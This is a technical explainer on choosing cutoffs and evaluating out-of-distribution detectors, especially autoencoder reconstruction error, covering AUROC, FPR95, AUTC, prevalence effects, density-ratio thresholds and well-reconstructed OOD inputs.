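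Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful is unrealistic for the chest X-ray classifier. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a miss could lead to a wrong diagnosis. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the expected harm is 0.298 at a cutoff of 9 and 0.5 at 14, so the lower cutoff is better. The two cutoffs are equally good when a miss is about 50 times as harmful.

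Maximising Youden's J minimises the expected cost when (1 − π) × c_FP equals π × c_FN, because the expected cost is then proportional to FPR + 1 − TPR, or 1 − J. If 1% of inputs are OOD, developers who use Youden's J are in effect giving a miss 99 times as much weight as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for a hospital, but people who choose the rule because it seems neutral may not realise they are making this judgement.

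The cost rule needs the most information. The TPR comes from the outliers used for tuning, and π and the two costs are usually guesses. But the guesses are explicit, so developers can try a range of values and see whether the best cutoff changes.

### When OOD inputs are rare

Neither the TPR nor the FPR depends on how common OOD inputs are, because each describes one group alone. Precision does depend on it. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 X-rays, of which 1% are OOD, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images. Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. In general:

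precision = π × TPR/(π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that ignoring π when judging how much to trust an alarm is a form of the *base-rate fallacy*. In the hospital example, catching all 100 OOD images at the same FPR would raise the precision to only 17%. Cutting the FPR to 1% would raise it to 41%, even if the TPR dropped to 70%. When OOD inputs are this rare, most of the gain in precision must come from a lower FPR.

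Test sets can hide the problem because they often contain a far higher share of positives than real use would. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of software agents, 87% of the test runs were failures and precision was at least 97%. At an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 63%, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Rarity can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, one detector would have a precision of 57%, while a combination of several would have only 13% because its FPR was 9.4 times higher.

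*Structural Baselines Matter* recommends choosing the cutoff by how many alerts the staff can handle. This is close to fixing the FPR when nearly all inputs are ID. If the hospital's radiologists could review only 100 of the 10,000 images, the FPR would have to be below about 1%. The developers could set that cutoff without any OOD data.

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which plots precision against TPR. Hendrycks and Gimpel added it because AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. But an AUPR value applies only to the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports it separately for each share.

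### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

Many papers report FPR95, the FPR at a TPR of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is positive. If OOD inputs are positive, as they are here, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Many papers instead treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, defines it this way, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also describes it as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID.

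On the twenty errors, the first version gives 60%, because catching at least 95% of the OOD inputs requires a cutoff of 6. The second gives 50%, because accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs requires a cutoff of 14, which lets through half the OOD inputs. If the required rate is 90%, the figures become 20% and 30%, which reverses their order. Converting one figure into the other requires the full ROC curve.

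Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat OOD as the positive class, some treat ID as positive, and some don't state which they use. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the confusion is easy to miss. Some papers mix the two conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD as positive for the AUROC but measure FPR95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. With OOD as positive, the FPR at that point would be 5% by definition, so they must mean the share of OOD inputs accepted. *GOLD* (2025) defines FPR95 as a rate for OOD examples, but a few lines later explains it as the chance of mistaking ID samples for OOD. Readers should check the definition before comparing figures from two papers.

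### What AUROC hides about the cutoff

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a particular cutoff is sensible. If every error in the example doubled, their order would stay the same and the AUROC would remain 0.885, but the FPR at a cutoff of 9 would rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector of AI-written text. On text from a new domain, the detector separated human from machine writing very well, but its scores had shifted, so its default cutoff of 0.5 worked badly. Choosing a new cutoff by Youden's J on the test texts would fix this, but it requires labels that a deployed system would not have. The paper therefore treats that result as an upper limit on performance and suggests using a cutoff based on familiar validation data in deployment.

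Detectors with equal AUROCs can also perform very differently at the cutoffs people would use. Suppose detector A scores half of the OOD inputs higher than any ID input but cannot distinguish the other half from ID inputs. Detector B gives all OOD inputs scores distributed like those of the top-scoring half of ID inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At an FPR of 5%, A catches 52.5% of OOD inputs and B catches 10%. At an FPR of 50%, A catches 75% and B catches them all. A hospital that could tolerate few false alarms should choose A, but it couldn't determine this from the AUROCs.

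A real detector's curve can look like A's. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested several detectors on video game scenes, counting a scene as OOD if it came from a level the playing agent had not trained on. In one run, an autoencoder caught over 40% of the OOD scenes with no false alarms, although a different detector generally had the highest AUROC.

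AUROC can also understate the gap between a detector's reported and actual performance at a fixed cutoff. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares results on the kind of OOD data used to fit a detector with results on held-out OOD data. For the detectors with the largest gaps, the difference was much greater at a fixed cutoff than in AUROC. One of them appeared to miss 5% of OOD images but actually missed 35%.

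### Scoring only the low false positive rates

One remedy is to measure only the part of the ROC curve that matters. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cosmology competition that does this. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter that their light passes on its way to us. Cosmologists train networks on simulated maps of this matter, and the networks may give biased answers if the simulations differ from the real universe. In the competition's second phase, open for entries until October 2026, some test maps come from simulations with different physics, and entrants must give these maps higher OOD scores without having seen any examples of them.

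The organisers calculate the TPR at 100 values of the FPR between 0.001 and 0.05 and take the average. They chose this range because scientists rarely accept a higher risk of a false discovery. An FPR of 0.05 corresponds to weak evidence, and 0.001 to a strict test. The values are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half are below 0.007, and the smallest FPRs affect the average more than they would with linear spacing. Measuring an FPR of 0.001 takes at least a thousand ID inputs, and many more for a reliable estimate.

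The baseline results show how demanding this is:

| Method | Average TPR at low FPRs |
|---|---|
| Power spectrum, a standard summary of how matter clumps at each scale | 0.2143 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.1307 |
| Network trained to estimate cosmological parameters | 0.1053 |
| Random scores | 0.0128 |

The autoencoder compressed maps of about 250,000 pixels to eight numbers. At these strict cutoffs it caught an average of 13% of the OOD maps, ten times as many as random scores would but far fewer than the traditional statistic did. Dai and colleagues present this autoencoder as a simple starting point, so a better one may catch more. The competition measure ranks detectors over a range of suitable cutoffs, and scientists would still have to pick a cutoff from that range.

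### One cutoff for every kind of OOD input

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise AUROC for a different reason. A perfect AUROC means only that at least one cutoff separates the test data without mistakes. If the highest ID score is just below the lowest OOD score, a slightly different cutoff would cause errors. They prefer a detector with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, because its cutoff need not be exact.

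To measure this, they rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and plot both the FPR and the FNR against the cutoff. The *Area Under the Threshold Curve* (AUTC) is the average of the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the FNR curve)/2

Lower is better. It is 0 if every ID input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, and 0.5 for a detector whose scores carry no information. The first area equals the average ID score, and the second equals one minus the average OOD score. The AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between the two averages:

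AUTC = (1 + average ID score − average OOD score)/2

When divided by 25, the twenty errors average 0.312 for the ID inputs and 0.584 for the OOD inputs, so the AUTC is 0.364.

Rescaling is awkward for reconstruction errors because they have no natural maximum. If the highest OOD error were 100 instead of 25, that input would be even easier to detect and the AUROC would not change. But dividing by 100 would squeeze the other scores together, and the AUTC would worsen to 0.43. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC is sensitive to transformations of the scores and that it gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. They recommend reporting the two areas separately alongside it.

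Their other criticism is about how benchmarks set cutoffs. A benchmark usually tests a detector on several OOD datasets, one at a time, and figures such as the first version of FPR95 involve a separate cutoff for each. A deployed system has one cutoff and cannot know which kind of OOD input is coming. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrated the difference with detectors for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One was ODIN, and two of its OOD test sets were Tiny ImageNet, which contains photographs of many other things, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They set the cutoff in three ways:

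| How they set ODIN's cutoff | ID images wrongly flagged | Tiny ImageNet images missed | SVHN images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each OOD dataset, so that both error rates are equal | 4.7% for Tiny ImageNet, 18.5% for SVHN | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Once, to accept 95% of ID images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Once, to make both error rates equal on CIFAR-100, a third OOD dataset | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

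The separate cutoffs make the detector look best, but nobody could use them in practice. With the single cutoff based on ID images, the detector misses about half the house numbers. With the cutoff tuned on CIFAR-100, it catches most of them but also flags a fifth of all ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one cutoff, either on ID data or on OOD data kept out of the final test, and using it for every dataset.

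The same experiment gives less support to the AUTC. For each detector, the AUTC ranked the test sets in the same order as the AUROC. On Tiny ImageNet, a second detector, SNGP, had a better AUTC than ODIN. But with cutoffs set so that each wrongly flagged 5% of ID images, SNGP missed 14.1% of the OOD images and ODIN missed 4.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider separation makes a detector more reliable on new kinds of OOD input.

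## Why the best cutoff moves with the kind of shift

At any given cutoff, the FPR depends only on the reconstruction errors of ID inputs, so it is the same whether the OOD inputs are photographs of hands or X-rays showing an unseen disease. The TPR depends only on the errors of the OOD inputs, so it varies with the kind of shift.

*Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for the DataEval software library, shows this with real reconstruction errors. Its autoencoder learns from handwritten digits 0 to 7, and the cutoff is the 95th percentile of the training errors. On new images of the same digits, the FPR is 7.3%. The detector flags 27% of images of the unseen digits 8 and 9, about half of familiar digits turned on their side, and at least 84% of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The autoencoder trained for only three passes through the data, so a better one might catch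 more.

Each kind of shift thus has its own ROC curve. A cutoff corresponds to one point on each curve, all at the same FPR, but the best cutoff for one curve may be a poor one for another.

### Where the expected cost is lowest

Suppose developers want to minimise the expected cost. If they raise the cutoff slightly, ID inputs with errors between the old cutoff and the new one stop causing false alarms, which lowers the cost. OOD inputs in the same narrow range now get through, which raises it. At the best cutoff, the two effects cancel out:

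(1 − π) × c_FP × f_ID(τ) = π × c_FN × f_OOD(τ)

Here f_ID(τ) and f_OOD(τ) are the densities of the ID and OOD errors at the cutoff, meaning how tightly the errors cluster around that value. As before, π is the share of inputs that are OOD, and c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Rearranging gives the *density-ratio rule*:

f_OOD(τ)/f_ID(τ) = k, where k = (1 − π)c_FP/(π c_FN)

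When k is 1, the rule gives the same cutoff as maximising Youden's J. A larger k means OOD inputs are rarer or false alarms matter more. The best cutoff depends on the kind of shift because the shift changes the OOD density. It doesn't change the ID density and needn't change k.

The best possible score for whole inputs is a similar density ratio. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained only on ID data can estimate how typical an input is of those data, but that this estimate doesn't determine the ratio.

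If the ID and OOD errors follow bell curves with means μ_ID and μ_OOD and the same standard deviation σ, the rule has a simple solution. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a straight line in τ:

ln(f_OOD(τ)/f_ID(τ)) = (μ_OOD − μ_ID) × (τ − (μ_ID + μ_OOD)/2)/σ²

Setting this equal to ln k and solving for τ gives the best cutoff, provided the OOD mean is higher than the ID mean:

τ* = (μ_ID + μ_OOD)/2 + σ² ln k/(μ_OOD − μ_ID)

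The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second term is zero when k is 1. For other values of k, it moves the cutoff away from the midpoint, and the shift is larger when the means are closer together.

### A model with four kinds of input

Suppose a detector's reconstruction errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 for every kind of input. The mean error is 10 for ID inputs, 13 for near OOD inputs and 22 for far OOD inputs. Smooth OOD images, such as nearly blank pictures, have a mean error of only 6 because they are easy to reconstruct.

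With k = 1, the best cutoff is 16 for far OOD and 11.5 for near OOD. The table also includes the 95th percentile of the ID errors, a cutoff that developers can set without OOD data.

| Cutoff | ID inputs flagged (FPR) | Near OOD flagged | Far OOD flagged | Smooth images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, best for far OOD | 0.13% | 6.7% | 99.87% | Almost none |
| 11.5, best for near OOD | 22.7% | 77.3% | Almost 100% | 0.3% |
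| 13.29, 95th percentile of ID errors | 5% | 44% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |

Developers who tune on far OOD inputs get a cutoff of 16, which makes hardly any mistakes on their test data but misses 93% of near OOD inputs. If they tune on near OOD inputs and then face far OOD inputs, their cutoff of 11.5 catches practically all of them but flags nearly a quarter of ID inputs, compared with about one in 740 at a cutoff of 16.

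For k = 1, tuning on the wrong kind of OOD input reduces balanced accuracy more when near OOD arrives than when far OOD does. The cutoff tuned on far OOD has a balanced accuracy of 53% on near OOD, compared with 77% for the best cutoff. The cutoff tuned on near OOD has a balanced accuracy of 89% on far OOD, compared with 99.9% for the best cutoff. If false alarms were much more harmful than misses, tuning on near OOD could be the worse mistake. Developers can measure the FPR on ID data before deployment, but they need examples of near OOD inputs to measure how many the detector misses.

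Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that tuning the cutoff on near OOD can raise the FPR, though they used scores from classifiers instead of reconstruction errors. With a cutoff tuned on house numbers, the SNGP detector missed 5.0% of house numbers and had an FPR of 5.0%. Tuning the cutoff on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, reduced the share of house numbers missed to 0.8% but raised the FPR to 16.2%.

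Far OOD data are also a poor guide because a range of cutoffs can separate them from ID data equally well. In a test set of 100 ID and 100 far OOD inputs from the model, the highest ID error would typically be about 15 and the lowest OOD error about 17. Any cutoff between them would make no mistakes on the test set, so the software's tie-breaking rule might decide which one is used. But a cutoff of 15 catches 16% of near OOD inputs, while a cutoff of 17 catches only 2%. Developers who have only far OOD data should therefore find the full range of equally good cutoffs, and choose the low end if they are worried about near OOD inputs.

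### Why no cutoff catches the smooth images

Smooth images have lower errors on average than ID inputs, with the same spread. The detector flags a smaller share of them than of ID inputs at every cutoff, so their ROC curve lies below the diagonal and the AUROC is about 0.08.

Applying the formula for τ* to smooth images gives a cutoff of 8, which is the worst possible choice when k is 1. It flags 84% of ID inputs and 16% of smooth images. The densities are equal at 8, but the ratio of OOD to ID density falls as the error rises, so inputs below 8 are more likely to be OOD. Equal densities mark the best cutoff only if the ratio is rising at that point.

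Tuning can't solve this problem while the detector flags only high errors. Including smooth images among the tuning outliers would lower the average TPR at every useful cutoff, but still no cutoff would separate those images from ID inputs.

### Mixtures of near and far OOD

When a deployed system receives several kinds of OOD input, the density-ratio rule still applies if f_OOD is the density of the whole mixture. With equal shares of near and far OOD inputs and k = 1, the best cutoff is about 12.4. It gives an FPR of 11% and catches 61% of near OOD inputs and almost all far ones.

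This cutoff is much closer to 11.5 than to 16 because the detector catches practically all far OOD inputs at any cutoff in this range, so the choice depends almost entirely on the near OOD inputs. These make up half of the mixture. Halving their number has the same effect as doubling k, which moves the near cutoff from 11.5 to 12.4.

The mix of OOD inputs in the tuning set therefore affects the cutoff even if the set contains every kind that will arrive. If only a tenth of the OOD inputs were near, the best cutoff would be about 14.6, and the detector would catch 22% of the near ones. Developers who add many easy OOD examples to a tuning set may raise the cutoff and miss more of the difficult ones. They can avoid this by weighting each kind of OOD input by how often they expect it to arrive or how much harm a miss would do.

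### When OOD inputs are rare

If 1% of inputs are OOD and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, k is 99. The best cutoffs for near and far OOD inputs are then almost the same, at 17.6 and 17.5, but only because the detector misses nearly all near OOD inputs. At a cutoff of 17.6, it catches about 1% of them, compared with 99% of far OOD inputs.

Near OOD requires such a high cutoff because its density ratio rises slowly with error. An error of 13, the average for near OOD, is only about three times as likely from a near OOD input as from an ID input. When ID inputs are 99 times as common, most inputs with an error of 13 are ID, so flagging them would do more harm than good. If all OOD inputs were near OOD, even the best cutoff would reduce the expected loss from wrong decisions by less than half a percent compared with flagging nothing.

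The order of the two cutoffs reverses when k exceeds about 90, and the near-OOD cutoff becomes the higher one. If only 0.1% of inputs were OOD, the best cutoffs would be 20.7 for near OOD and 18.3 for far OOD.

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, k returns to 1 even though only 1% of inputs are OOD, and the best cutoffs are again 11.5 and 16. The kind of shift therefore matters most when OOD inputs are common or misses are very harmful.

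### When one cutoff isn't enough

The formula for τ* assumes equal spreads, but a collection of OOD images may be more varied than the training data. Suppose some OOD images are smooth and others are detailed, so their errors have the same mean as the ID errors, 10, but a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2. With k = 1, the density ratio equals 1 at 7.3 and 12.7. OOD inputs are more likely than ID inputs below 7.3 and above 12.7.

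A single cutoff of 12.7 catches 25% of these OOD inputs and flags 9% of ID inputs. Also flagging errors below 7.3 doubles both figures, to 50% and 17%, and doubles Youden's J. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as chance, even though unusually low and unusually high errors are both evidence that an input is OOD.

The opposite can happen if the OOD errors have a smaller spread than the ID errors. If the OOD errors have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1, their density is higher than the ID density only between 11.6 and 16.4. An input with an error of 20 would then be more likely to be ID. Developers should still be reluctant to accept such an input, because that conclusion depends on knowing exactly which kind of OOD input will arrive.

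### Misplaced cutoffs and overlapping scores

A detector can miss OOD inputs because the cutoff is in the wrong place or because ID and OOD scores overlap. At a cutoff of 16, the model detector misses 93% of near OOD inputs, mostly because the cutoff is too high. Lowering it to 11.5 reduces the misses to 23%, but the FPR is then also 23%, and no other cutoff gives a lower sum of the two rates. Only a different score could reduce the remaining mistakes, which occur because the reconstruction errors of ID and near OOD inputs overlap.

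Developers with labelled examples of the new shift can distinguish the two problems by plotting the ROC curve for that shift. If the curve passes close to the top-left corner but the current cutoff's point is far from that corner, moving the cutoff will help. If the whole curve stays away from the corner, they need a better score.

Both problems can occur together. In the experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the detector ODIN missed about half the house numbers when its cutoff came from ID images alone. Its AUROC on them was 89.9%, so a better cutoff was available. But their scores overlapped with those of the ID images, so even the cutoff that made the two error rates equal left both at 18.5%.

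Sometimes the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data themselves overlap, which is why *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) rules out perfect detection in the general case. In other cases the images differ, but the score doesn't reflect the difference.

Li and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in image classifiers. They trained a second classifier to separate ID from OOD images using only the original network's internal features, which are the numbers from which it computes its answer. The second classifier had the unfair advantage of learning from labelled examples of the OOD dataset it had to detect, but it still couldn't separate the two groups completely on difficult datasets. Even with the largest network tested, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, but their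 second classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have found differences that it missed.

Improving the score doesn't remove the dependence on the kind of shift. In the same study, a detector that measured distance in feature space gained over ten percentage points of AUROC on average when it used only the directions that best separated ID images from one OOD dataset. But on the network Li and colleagues used to check transfer, directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. Tuning the score on one kind of OOD input can therefore make detection worse on other kinds, just as tuning the cutoff can.

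Li and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional example. The ID and OOD data follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores each point by its distance from 0, the true centre of the ID data, has an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the reference point far to the left raises this to 0.92, because points further right then always score higher, but the new reference point describes the ID data very poorly. If the OOD data were instead centred on −2, the moved reference point would give an AUROC of 0.08, while the true centre would still give 0.86.

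### Whether detectors respond more to appearance or content

Near-OOD inputs often have unfamiliar content but a familiar appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD datasets as also having a large covariate shift, which makes them easier to detect. A detector could therefore do well on far-OOD inputs mainly by responding to appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that most earlier detectors worked this way, even though researchers intended them to find new content.

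Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the two effects. They built a dataset of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, the standard set of 1,000 classes used to train many image classifiers. The photographs came from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which its creators assembled in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the images should differ from those in ImageNet-1K in content but hardly in appearance. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the familiar ones. They left out the viola, for example, because it looks too much like the violin.

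They then tested nine detectors, averaging the results over 13 classifiers. One test measured how often each detector gave photographs of new classes higher OOD scores than altered images of familiar classes. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to give the altered images higher scores.

| Detector's score | New classes against ordinary familiar photographs | New classes against corrupted familiar photographs | New classes against sketches of familiar classes |
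|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top class | 79.8% | 55.5% | 46.4% |
| ViM, which combines features and raw outputs | 79.8% | 46.4% | 31.8% |
| Distance to the nearest training images in feature space | 59.3% | 39.7% | 26.3% |

All nine detectors fell below 50% on sketches and on ImageNet-R, another set of familiar classes with a changed appearance. On corrupted photographs, five of the nine stayed slightly above 50%.

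Sketches might be easier to detect than new classes because they are farther from the training data, but a test by Yang and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its closest match in ImageNet-1K. At similar distances, three of the newer detectors still detected images from ImageNet-R more easily than new classes. This result depends on how well the network's distances match the detectors' task.

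They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked the photograph as more familiar than only 62% of the new-class images, down from 99% before the zoom. This is a single picture, but it shows that a harmless change in appearance can greatly alter a score.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a partly different conclusion. They divided images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift, and tested eight detectors on these images. For the detector based on the classifier's confidence, the AUROC changed by an average of 5.6 percentage points per level of semantic shift and 2.0 points per level of covariate shift. Semantic shift had the larger effect for seven of the eight detectors.

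The two studies may disagree because they used different ranges of images. Long and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. When they used generated images in styles such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged the images better as the style moved farther from ordinary photographs. This fits the *ImageNet-OOD* results on sketches. A given level of style change also may not be as large as the same level of content change, so the results don't establish that detectors are generally more sensitive to content.

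More recent work supports the narrower claim that detection varies greatly with the kind of shift. *TASTE* (2026) reports substantial differences between datasets and between types of corruption. None of the detectors in *ImageNet-OOD* used reconstruction error, so the effects it reports may differ in size for autoencoders.

A single score can't show why an input is unusual, which limits what a cutoff can do. Suppose blurred X-rays had a mean error of 16 in the four-population model, while X-rays with an unseen disease had a mean of 13. A hospital might want to flag the disease but accept the blur. The cutoff of 11.5 would catch 77% of the X-rays with the disease, but it would also flag 99% of the blurred ones. Raising the cutoff would make the detector miss most of the X-rays with the disease before it accepted most of the blurred ones.

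A change in appearance can also affect familiar and unfamiliar content at once, as when fog covers every scene a driving system sees. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) finds that existing detectors perform worse under such changes, and proposes updating the score during use instead of fixing it after training. In the model, if fog raised every error by 3, the best cutoffs would also rise by 3. A detector that kept its old cutoff of 11.5 would flag 77% of familiar scenes.

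## Out-of-distribution inputs that are reconstructed well

The smooth images in the four-population model have lower errors than ID inputs, so no upper cutoff catches them. Real autoencoders also reconstruct several kinds of OOD input too well for an upper cutoff to catch. Some of these inputs are easy to copy, while others lie on the surface that the model has learned but far from the training data. These causes affect different shifts and need different remedies.

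### Zero error far from the training data

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder copies some inputs perfectly no matter how far they are from the training data. When fully trained on data centred on zero, such a model projects inputs onto a flat surface with d dimensions, one for each number in the code. Let V be a matrix whose columns are d perpendicular unit vectors that span this surface. An input x, written as a row, then has the code xV and the copy xVVᵀ. Because the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves any code unchanged.

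Now take any code c and decode it to get the input a = cVᵀ. The copy of a is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero. It can also be as far from the data as one likes. Decoding preserves distances, so a is as far from the copy of a training input x as c is from the code of x. By Pythagoras' theorem, a is at least that far from x itself. The training codes fill a limited region, so a code more than δ away from all of them gives an input more than δ away from all the training data.

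A linear autoencoder may learn other weights, such as VC for the encoder and C⁻¹Vᵀ for the decoder, where C is any invertible matrix. C and C⁻¹ cancel, so the reconstruction is the same. In the earlier example with data on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (100, 100) has an error of 0, even if the training data stop at (1, 1), about 140 units away.

Linear models can also reconstruct mixtures of normal inputs well. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear model that reconstructs several kinds of normal input perfectly must do the same for all their sums. A model that perfectly reconstructs every 4 and every 7 would therefore also reconstruct a faint 4 printed over a faint 7. Only a nonlinear model can reconstruct each kind perfectly and still reconstruct the mixtures poorly.

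### What ReLU and sigmoid units change

A nonlinear network can have the same fault. For data on the line, the simplest ReLU autoencoder uses the same weights as the linear one, plus a constant that keeps its hidden unit's input positive for all normal points. The unit then passes (100, 100) through as well. Larger ReLU networks also become linear far from the data, because the ReLUs eventually stop switching on or off as the input moves farther out. Hein and colleagues used the same property to explain overconfident classifiers.

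The linear function far from the training data may not be a perfect projection, so the error can grow slowly with distance instead of staying at zero. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data. With one round cloud of 100 points, they found an area well outside the cloud where the error was lower than in much of the cloud. With two clouds, they also found a low-error area between them.

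Sigmoid units level off when their input is very large or very small, so they can't keep extending the data's direction indefinitely. With one cloud of training points, the low-error region of a sigmoid network ended close to the outermost points. With two clouds, the sigmoids fitted to each cloud overlapped, and the error along a line between the clouds was lower than for many normal points. Sigmoids therefore mostly prevent failures beyond the data, but not between clouds. They also make deep networks hard to train.

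Image autoencoders usually have ReLUs inside and sigmoids in the last layer, which keep the copy's brightness between 0 and 1. No image can be the equivalent of (100, 100), so the proof's arbitrarily distant inputs do not exist for images. Images can still combine ordinary pixel values in unfamiliar ways, and Bouman and Heskes looked for such images next.

### Non-digits with lower errors than digits

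Bouman and Heskes trained convolutional autoencoders on handwritten digits, encoding each image as only two numbers, which let them search the codes on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

With a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the search found an image that isn't a digit but shares some features with those digits. Its code lay outside the area containing the training digits' codes, yet its error was only 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. (These figures must be sums over all pixels, because a mean squared error can't exceed 1 when brightness runs from 0 to 1.) With another network, trained on 0 and 1, the search found a blend of both digits where the codes of the two classes meet. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61.

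Any upper cutoff that accepts even one training image would also accept these non-digits. But the search favoured low errors, because the decoder produced the images and two numbers can describe all their detail, which isn't true of real handwriting. The experiment shows that such images exist and that an attacker could construct them, but not that they are likely to arise by accident.

Whether a network has the fault depends on the random seed and on which digits count as normal, and it can change from one training pass to the next. One region that looked suspicious turned out to contain slanted 1s, which a good detector should accept. Developers who have only normal data can't tell from test results whether a network has the fault, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for it. Searching a grid is impractical when the code has many dimensions, but an algorithm that follows the gradient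 of the error could do the search.

### Measuring distance in the code

A natural remedy for inputs that lie on the learned surface but far from the data is to check where their codes fall. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added this distance to the reconstruction error:

score = α × D(z) + β × reconstruction error, where D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

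Here z is the input's code, μ is the average training code, and Σ describes how the training codes vary and correlate. D is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for a single number is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose the training data in the line example are spread evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their codes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The point (3, 3) has a reconstruction error of 0, but its code is almost nine standard deviations from the mean. The weights α and β put the two parts on a common scale and are set using held-out ID data, without OOD examples.

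Denouden and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on each handwritten digit and treated the other nine digits as OOD. For each digit, they chose the code width that worked best with reconstruction error alone. Adding the distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. Some of the results were:

| ID digit | Numbers in the code | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, error and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
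| 1 | 4 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| 7 | 4 | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 77.8% | 83.6% |

The result for the digit 5 shows that adding the distance can make detection worse. The code has only two numbers, so other digits may land among the codes of the 5s, in which case the distance adds noise to a score that was already good.

The method also assumes that the training codes form one cluster. If they form two, the average code can lie in the gap between them. The distance to it is then smallest in that gap, which is where Bouman and Heskes found their blend of 0 and 1. They doubt that distances or densities in the code are reliable in general, because an anomaly can have the same code as normal data. The method should therefore work better for inputs beyond the edge of the data than for inputs between clusters.

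Later methods make the comparison more local. Because the normal level of error differs between regions of the code space, *ARES* (2022) compares an input's error with what is normal for similar codes and adds a second score for how rare the code is. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines reconstruction with the distances to several typical examples, or prototypes, so that its model can represent more than one cluster.

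### Copying through a wide code

In experiments by Denouden and colleagues, reconstruction error was a worse detector when the code was wider. With the digit 2 as ID, its AUROC was 90.0% for a code of 4 numbers, 73.8% for 32, and 65.2% for 798, which is about the number of pixels in the image. Adding the distance in the code raised the AUROC to 93.7% at a width of 64, but lowered it at widths of 512 and above.

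Cai and colleagues responded to this concern by arguing that a sufficiently narrow code prevents copying. A narrow code does prevent an autoencoder from copying every input, but it doesn't guarantee high errors on OOD inputs. Bouman and Heskes used a code of two numbers, partly to rule out copying, and still found their well-reconstructed non-digits.

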